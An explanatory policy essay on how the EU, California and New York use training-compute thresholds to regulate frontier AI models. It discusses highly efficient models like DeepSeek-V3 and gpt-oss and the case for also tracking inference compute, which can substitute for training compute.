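# Regulating highly efficient AI models: pilot schemes and the case for tracking inference compute

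## What compute thresholds count and what they leave out

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI model is subject to extra legal duties. The computation counted is the arithmetic performed to train the model. The European Union included such a threshold in its AI Act in 2024, California followed in September 2025, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws are meant to cover the small group of most advanced general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots and coding agents, without placing the same burden on university laboratories and start-ups.

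Two technical developments make this method less reliable. Some developers need much less training compute than their rivals did to reach high capability, so their highly efficient models can stay under a threshold that equally capable models exceed. Many recent models also gain capability from inference compute, the computation they use while working on a user's request, which the thresholds do not count. Some researchers therefore want governments to track inference compute as well. A cautious government could start with a pilot, a time-limited trial of a rule on a defined group of models.

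### Training, running and counting

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens, each a short word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After repeating this over trillions of tokens, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Running the finished model on a request is called inference. The model processes the request and generates its answer one token at a time.

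Both activities consist of enormous numbers of additions and multiplications, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. A FLOP count here is a total, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. At that speed, ten thousand such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach California's, 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

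The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for a hardware-based estimate of this kind and also for one based on the model's architecture. For an estimate from the architecture, engineers commonly use two approximations:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

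Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The factor of 2 arises because each active parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much compute. That makes the factor for training 2 + 4 = 6. Both formulas leave out some work, chiefly the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text.

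Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Generating a token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14, or one part in 45 billion of the training compute. Because training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and inference takes 2, total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Here that is 45 trillion tokens, or 450 such answers for each of 100 million users. For systems with very many users, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

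### Why legislators chose training compute

The case for training compute thresholds starts with the fact that a FLOP count gives a rough idea of what a model can do. As developers use more computation to train larger models on more data, prediction errors fall along smooth curves known as scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Ability rises less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, failed almost entirely at arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests score answers.

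Practical advantages, such as how soon a developer knows a model's training compute, matter at least as much in the legal texts. The EU's reasoning, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can tell early that a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing this. Test results and user numbers arrive much later, so Heim and Koessler reject them as a way of deciding which models to look at first.

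The figure is also simple. The European Commission notes that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise FLOP thresholds on almost every other ground, but they accept the need for a clear cutoff because a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers too uncertain. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold applies only to well-funded firms. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company that rents out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the customer's model works.

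The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. The department must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outside parties can verify. Any rule based on inference compute will face the same demands.

### A first filter

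In Heim and Koessler's account, crossing a compute threshold is the first step in a longer process. The developer notifies the regulator and carries out evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. The threshold alerts regulators to potentially dangerous models and makes companies spend money on understanding them. Heim and Koessler would also let a regulator require precautionary safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that danger begins at a particular number of FLOP, and Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and risk estimates are better measures of danger. But those measures are much harder to produce, and somebody has to decide which models to test.

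Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act refers to an "initial threshold" that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with capability benchmarks. The European Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy".

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that a compute threshold will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They add that a firm might stop training just short of the threshold to escape regulation, and release a more error-prone model as a result. For a threshold used as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, so highly efficient models are a bigger problem than large, harmless ones. When the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to file some reports and have the model evaluated, after which the regulator can relax. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never get the evaluation that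 would have exposed it.

Heim and Koessler anticipated this difficulty in 2024 but expected it to develop slowly, as better algorithms gradually reduced the compute needed for a given capability. They also point out that greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, since the same number of FLOP produces more capability, but also a reason to raise it, since cheaper training brings smaller firms over a fixed threshold and burdens them.

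### The rules in late 2026

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language, or produce images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. By the first formula above, that corresponds to a model of one billion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a figure retained in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page. Above this threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A provider may seek to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April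 that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a model above it, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require further legislation.

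Many summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, describe a text that no longer applies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. The original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, as well as models made by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a model above those limits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. That clause was the only provision in either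 state's law that could have covered a small, cheap model derived from a large one.

The federal government has used training compute for two further purposes. The Treasury Department restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI, using thresholds that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on very large models until President Trump revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates both the order and the EU's Act "silent" on inference.

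| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | Further conditions and effect | Status in October 2026 | Computation at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest | In force | No count: Article 51 refers to computation "used for its training" |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Transparency and incident reports; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | No count; large developers report on risks from internal use |
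| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same revenue test and largely the same duties as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No count; large developers report on risks from internal use |
| US Treasury outbound-investment rule | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 for systems trained primarily on biological sequence data; 10^23 for notification | Prohibits certain investments and requires notice of others | Took effect 2 January 2025 | All the figures in Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's summary concern training |
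| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked | "Silent" in Ansari's rating; a separate duty covered large computing clusters |

### Computation at use

The EU counts only the compute used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data (Recital 111). California and New York also count the developer's later modifications, so their totals can grow after release, but only through further training. None of the three counts the compute used to answer users' questions.

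Both state laws treat the use of a model as a source of risk. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months unless it has arranged another reasonable schedule. Neither law requires the developer to state how much computation that use involved. The duties also fall on whoever trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. A company could therefore run another firm's model on large amounts of rented computing power without having any duties under that law.

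Executive Order 14110 came somewhat closer to tracking inference compute. Besides setting a threshold for models, it required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler observe that such clusters can run models as well as train them. But the government would have learned only how fast an operator's machines could compute, not how much computing they did or for what purpose.

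Leaving out inference compute is understandable, because a single request uses almost none compared with a training run, and inference compute lacks most of the features that made training compute attractive to legislators. It accumulates after release, varies from one request to the next, and may be spread across many operators whom the developer does not control. Ansari nevertheless considers the gap serious, because a developer or user can get more capability from a finished model, without further training, by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. In the invented example above, a user who lets the model generate a million tokens on one problem instead of a thousand raises the compute used for that task from 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The model's training compute stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

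## What makes a model highly efficient

Calling a model efficient can mean three things, each of which matters to regulators. The model may reach a fixed level of capability with less training compute than a legal threshold, so it escapes the automatic duties whatever it can do. It may be more capable than its training compute would suggest, judging by comparable models, which shows that training compute is a poor guide to capability. Or it may be cheap to run, so it can spread to many users, some of whom will run it on their own machines, where neither the developer nor the regulator can monitor its use.

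Here, a highly efficient model is one that performs as well as models trained with much more compute. Its degree of efficiency is the training compute that comparable models needed divided by the training compute it used. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has an efficiency ratio of ten. The ratio depends on the date of the comparison, because methods improve and almost any new model looks efficient beside models two years older.

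A model can have one of these properties and lack another. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) identifies OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as probably the first model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. A model that matched GPT-4 today after training on 9 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the EU's threshold, but it would not count as highly efficient, since other developers have trained better models with less compute. A model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP that equalled rivals trained on 10^26 FLOP would be highly efficient, but the EU would still presume that it poses systemic risk.

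### The arithmetic for published models

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with enough detail for outsiders to estimate its training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the formula for training compute:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

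DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the test results and the listing are both right, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as a model trained with more than three times as much compute.

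Comparisons with closed models are unreliable because outsiders usually have to guess the training compute. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores. This method assumes the usual relation between compute and capability, so it can't show that a model departs from that relation. DeepSeek's own estimate of its full training cost, $5.6 million for 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, leaves out the research and experiments that came first.

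The same calculation puts DeepSeek's large model of 2026 just below the EU's threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure excludes post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then combined their skills in a single model. It also excludes part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. An extra 3 or 4 per cent from these sources would put V4-Pro over the threshold.

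OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. OpenAI disclosed that the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and the smaller one just over a tenth as many. Epoch's estimate for the larger model implies that each chip averaged about 650 trillion operations per second. That is a third of the chip's rated speed for 8-bit numbers but two thirds of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers, a share that large training runs seldom reach. If OpenAI used the 16-bit format, a figure near 3 × 10^24 FLOP is more likely. Both figures for the larger model are well below 10^25 FLOP.

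| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's threshold | FLOP per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 7.4 × 10^10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.8 × 10^10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.6 × 10^10 |
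| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | – | 4.9 × 10^24 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | – | 5.5 × 10^23 (Epoch AI) | 5.5% | 7.2 × 10^9 |

The last column applies the formula for inference compute to a single token. On these figures, gpt-oss-120b took about 1.5 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but needs a seventh of the compute to generate a token. The difference in memory is just as large. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would not fit on eight 80-gigabyte chips, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one, according to OpenAI's Chinese-language launch announcement, *gpt-oss 登場* (2025). The smaller gpt-oss model runs on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory.

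Computation per token is an incomplete measure of efficiency. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs about a quarter of V4-Pro's computation for each token, but DeepSeek found that Flash needs a larger thinking budget to match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, which offsets part of the saving. The formula also ignores differences in design. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 55 billion active parameters, more than V4-Pro has, but reports up to six times the output speed of leading public models at equal accuracy.

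### Where the savings come from

Mixture of experts is the best-known source of efficiency. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks 4 experts out of 128. The model has 117 billion parameters to store what it has learned, but each token passes through only 5.1 billion of them, in training as well as in use. Engineers are still improving the design. The baseline model in *EMO* (2026) is a slightly modified version of OLMoE, an earlier mixture-of-experts model. After training on 1 trillion tokens, it consistently outperformed OLMoE, which had trained on 5 trillion tokens from the same data. Other architectures are efficient in other ways. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many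 tokens.

Better data has a similar effect, since a model learns more from each token when the developer removes duplicates and junk and adds well-chosen material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which DeepSeek published in September, describes a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, with 16 billion parameters active when it generates text. Its training therefore took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. In DeepSeek's own tests, the version before post-training was comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, which the company attributes partly to better training data. DeepSeek also changed the architecture, so it is unclear from this result how much the data contributed.

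Training a small model for longer mainly reduces the compute needed to run it, and requires extra training compute, though it is often listed as an efficiency gain. DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla model suggested that a fixed amount of training compute yields the lowest error at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. Its training took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been more capable, but would have needed fifteen times as much compute to generate each token.

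Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the size of models relative to the Chinchilla optimum has been falling by about half every 15 months. Overtraining a small model uses more training compute than its level of capability requires, which makes the model more likely to exceed a compute threshold. The trend towards small models is nonetheless sometimes taken as a sign that these thresholds are failing.

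Distillation can save more than any of these methods. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which contain more information than raw text. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. DeepSeek-V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and OpenAI drew on its internal models, including o3, for gpt-oss.

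The essay also describes large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the software rewards good answers. The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent after training that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. Part of such a gain comes from the model reasoning for longer when it is used.

### Distilled, specialised and fine-tuned models

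The definition of a highly efficient model is hardest to apply when some of the relevant compute was used outside the model's own training. DistilBERT is nearly as capable as its teacher, BERT, and its own training took about 1/33 of the compute. If the teacher's training is included, the total rises to 103 per cent of the teacher's compute, and the advantage disappears. The larger total measures the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time, while the smaller one measures what another developer needs to copy it with access to the teacher. The compute needed for copying matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities, so a distilled model should count as highly efficient, however the law treats the teacher's compute.

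This difficulty is greater with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, counts 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP across the training stages of the larger of its two models and concludes that the model is well below the EU's threshold. That is a twentieth of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a fine-tuned model keeps most of what its starting model learned, whereas a student acquires its abilities in its own training run. Counting only the added training would make almost any fine-tuned model look highly efficient. Its ratio should therefore include the compute of the starting model, and on that basis a fine-tuned large model is about as efficient as the original.

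Narrow models use little compute because their tasks are small compared with learning to handle language in general, so low compute alone does not make them efficient. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, at 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates about 10^21 FLOP for one widely used model of protein sequences and 6 × 10^21 for another. To count as efficient, such models would have to outperform other protein models that used similar compute. They may still be dangerous, and rules for highly efficient general-purpose models will not solve this problem. Pilz and colleagues warn that tools like AlphaFold could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Even the special threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times AlphaFold's compute.

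Some general-purpose models are efficient at only a few tasks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 15 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. It essentially matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a benchmark of Korean office work, which gives it a ratio of more than ten on that benchmark. On English tasks, its developers compare it only with the strongest models of similar size.

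A low FLOP count doesn't show that a model is efficient unless its capability is also tested. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold, but a model with that count could be efficient or merely small. A claim of high efficiency has to name the capability and the models used for comparison. A claim that a model is dangerous needs the same detail. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly equals its o4-mini model on reasoning tests, but when the company fine-tuned it for misuse, the model did not reach the level of risk that OpenAI classes as "High".

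### How fast efficiency improves

Efficiency gains are best documented in image recognition. Pilz and colleagues cite one study in which the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell by 97.7 per cent in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A later study found that requirements halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Requirements fell in steps as separate inventions appeared.

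Estimates for language models vary far more and include yearly gains of about 3 times, about 6 times and 16 to 60 times. This is partly because they measure different things. Estimates based on prediction error in pre-training leave out gains from distillation and post-training. Estimates based on the benchmark scores of finished models include those gains, but they also count improvements from longer reasoning during use and from training aimed at the benchmarks. Uncertainty about the compute of closed models affects both kinds of estimate.

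If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes 1 / log10(r) years. A capability that now needs 10^25 FLOP would therefore need 10^24 after:

- about 2.1 years at 3 times a year
- about 1.3 years at 6 times a year
- about 10 months at 16 times a year, or 7 months at 60 times

The highest rate is hard to believe as a long-term trend. If the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, after three years the capability would need only 5 × 10^19 FLOP, half of what AlphaFold took. The rate may still hold for a shorter period in which many developers catch up with a recent advance, partly by copying it through distillation. For planning, a range of seven months to two years reflects the uncertainty better than any single figure. A legislature that revises a threshold every few years could fall behind at any of these rates.

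### The access effect and the performance effect

Rapid gains in efficiency can help both small and large developers, so small developers will not necessarily overtake large ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets. When a new method cuts the necessary compute to a tenth, a small company can build last year's leading model, while a leading company can use the same method in a much larger training run.

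Pilz and colleagues model three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little. As efficiency improves, a new capability appears first in the heaviest spenders' models, then reaches the middle group, and finally becomes available to almost anyone. By then, the heaviest spenders have developed more advanced capabilities. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these companies will probably also be the first to discover dangerous capabilities, and that governments can learn a good deal by watching them closely. The main reply to alarm about efficient models is therefore that a threshold aimed at the largest training runs would still cover the models in which new dangers are most likely to appear. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning,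 which fits this pattern.

The reply relies on a model in which every group has equal access to new methods and uses only the AI systems it trains itself. These assumptions hold only in part. Leading companies keep some methods secret, which lengthens their lead, but publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to everyone at once. The lead also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. The most capable model also doesn't always come from the largest training run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even as the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

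A more basic difficulty is that some capabilities, such as helping someone produce a pathogen, remain dangerous even when better models exist elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could use their stronger models for defence, but they concede that this may fail where attack is easier than protection. For example, even a very good protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For such capabilities, the performance effect gives governments a warning, and the access effect determines how long they have to act. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained on 10^25 FLOP, developers with a tenth of that compute could reproduce it about two years later at the slowest rate above and within seven months at the fastest.

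## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Developers with small budgets can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computation for each task, without waiting for cheaper training methods. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. With a technique that repeatedly merges several of a model's own answers, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The amount of training compute that extra inference can replace varies widely between tasks, partly because some answers are much easier to check than others.

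### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel scaling. In sequential scaling, the model writes out more working before it answers, or criticises and revises a draft, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same problem many times independently, and a rule then picks one answer, such as the most common or the highest-scoring. Search combines the two by extending several partial solutions, scoring them and continuing with the most promising.

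Ten separate attempts of 10,000 tokens take somewhat less computation than a single attempt of 100,000, because each token takes more computation as the text grows longer.

Longer reasoning has had the most visible effect on commercial models. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the gain from reasoning on three tests of science and mathematics was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Training made much of this gain possible. Goemans and colleagues point out that extra inference did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning made models better at using it.

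In game-playing programs, training compute has also replaced inference compute. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo played Go, a more complex game, at a superhuman level while examining far fewer positions, because DeepMind had trained one network to propose good moves and another to judge the resulting positions.

### Why a checker matters

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 460. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, and a model may be unable to solve some problems however many attempts it makes.

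A correct answer is useful only if someone can find it among the wrong ones. A majority vote will usually miss a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts, but automatic tests for code, or software that checks mathematical proofs, can identify it with little compute.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses two measures to separate these cases. Pass@k counts a success if any of k attempts is correct, which assumes a perfect checker, so every further attempt can help. N@k allows the system to submit only n of its k attempts, so the gains level off once the filter that chooses the submissions can no longer pick out the best ones.

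Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how many correct answers a poor selection method can lose. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems. In 457 of the 500 cases, at least one program was correct. When the same model read the three programs and chose one, it submitted a correct program in only 376 cases. Running the programs on the examples published with each problem, and keeping the one that passed the most, raised the number to 453 and cost less. Much of the difference came from 61 cases in which the model's choice was unusable but keeping the first program would have given a correct answer.

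The mathematics problems came with no such examples, and a model acting as judge chose the correct answer in 186 of 292 cases, compared with 182 for voting, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-checking can also make results worse. On 160 office-type tasks carried out through apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 when it worked straight through and 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

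*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result using a mathematical model of sampling and scoring. The paper concludes that extra inference compute helps more than extra training compute when the scoring model is accurate and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks become harder.

### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson's report for Epoch AI is the usual source for the exchange rate between training and inference compute. They estimate it by finding different combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same level of performance. If training compute falls by a factor of F, inference compute must rise by a factor of F^s to maintain that level, where s is the exchange rate. A tenfold cut in training compute therefore requires ten times as much inference compute per task at s = 1, and a hundred times as much at s = 2.

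Their overall estimates depend on the type of task. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Type of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute | Exchange rate (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or skills | About 1 order of magnitude | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 2 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | About 2 orders | 2 to 3 orders | 1 to 1.5 |
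| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures, such as programming and formal proof | 3 to 4 orders | 5 to 6 orders | 1.25 to 2 |

On these figures, when answers are easy to check, inference compute can replace much more training compute, raising the maximum saving from tenfold to a thousandfold or more. Easy checking does not reduce the amount of inference compute needed for a given saving.

The evidence for the larger savings is thin. Villalobos and Atkinson used published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generated large numbers of programs for each problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, about 1.45 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute replaced 1 order of magnitude of training compute. The much larger saving with unlimited submissions comes from a curve extended over twice the range of the data. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it,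 particularly because gains levelled off on an easier set of mathematics problems.

Their experiments with the board game Hex show that the rate can change with the level of performance. They tested agents of different sizes and varied the amount of search before each move. Among weaker players, slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1 order of magnitude of training. Among strong players, only 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, and at perfect play no exchange was possible.

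In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the rate in the opposite direction, writing that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. This matches the range of s = 1 to 2 but doesn't independently confirm it, since Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson and the earlier Hex research they built on. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses the same estimates in a proposal for legislators.

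### Curves of equal capability

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the combinations that give the same performance form a roughly L-shaped line. The line is almost vertical at its left end because, below a certain amount of training, no realistic amount of inference will reach that performance. It is almost flat at its right end because further training hardly reduces the inference needed. A developer can exchange one for the other on reasonable terms only around the bend, where the rate is better than 6 to 1 by Villalobos and Atkinson's definition. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also limits the exchange to a range that often spans a few orders of magnitude.

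Combining techniques can extend the range over which inference compute can replace training compute. In Hex, the savings from changing the model's size and from adding search were almost additive. Villalobos and Atkinson expect this to be unusual, since techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They estimate that combinations can save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude in practice, unless answers are easy to check.

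A rate above 1 can still save compute overall, because the rate compares ratios and a training run uses vastly more compute than a single answer. The invented model used earlier, with 100 billion active parameters, was trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spends 2 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens. At s = 1.5, a model trained on a tenth of that compute would need about 32 times as much computation for an equally good answer, or 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP. The developer saves 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP in training, and the extra inference uses up that saving only after about 1.3 billion answers.

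A company with 100 million users would reach that number after 13 answers per user, so training the larger model would soon take less compute in total. But a small group with a few thousand difficult problems would save almost the whole difference in training compute by using the smaller model. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to offer cheap-to-run versions to the public, and to use more capable and expensive versions internally or sell them to a few customers.

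### A test on recent models

Ruiloba Portilla's study, published in August 2026, tests how far inference compute can replace training compute in newer models. He carried it out during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such a ban would fail if extra inference could make a permitted model as capable as a prohibited one.

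He took benchmark scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and matched them with Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The main analysis uses four benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many subjects
- Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents

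For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla divided the runs by number of tokens used into eight bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with the number of tokens at first, then levelled off or fell. He repeated the analysis for models released in each half-year. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, but extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period. On most benchmarks the best-scoring model used more tokens in later periods, so newer models seem to benefit from more reasoning before it stops helping. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

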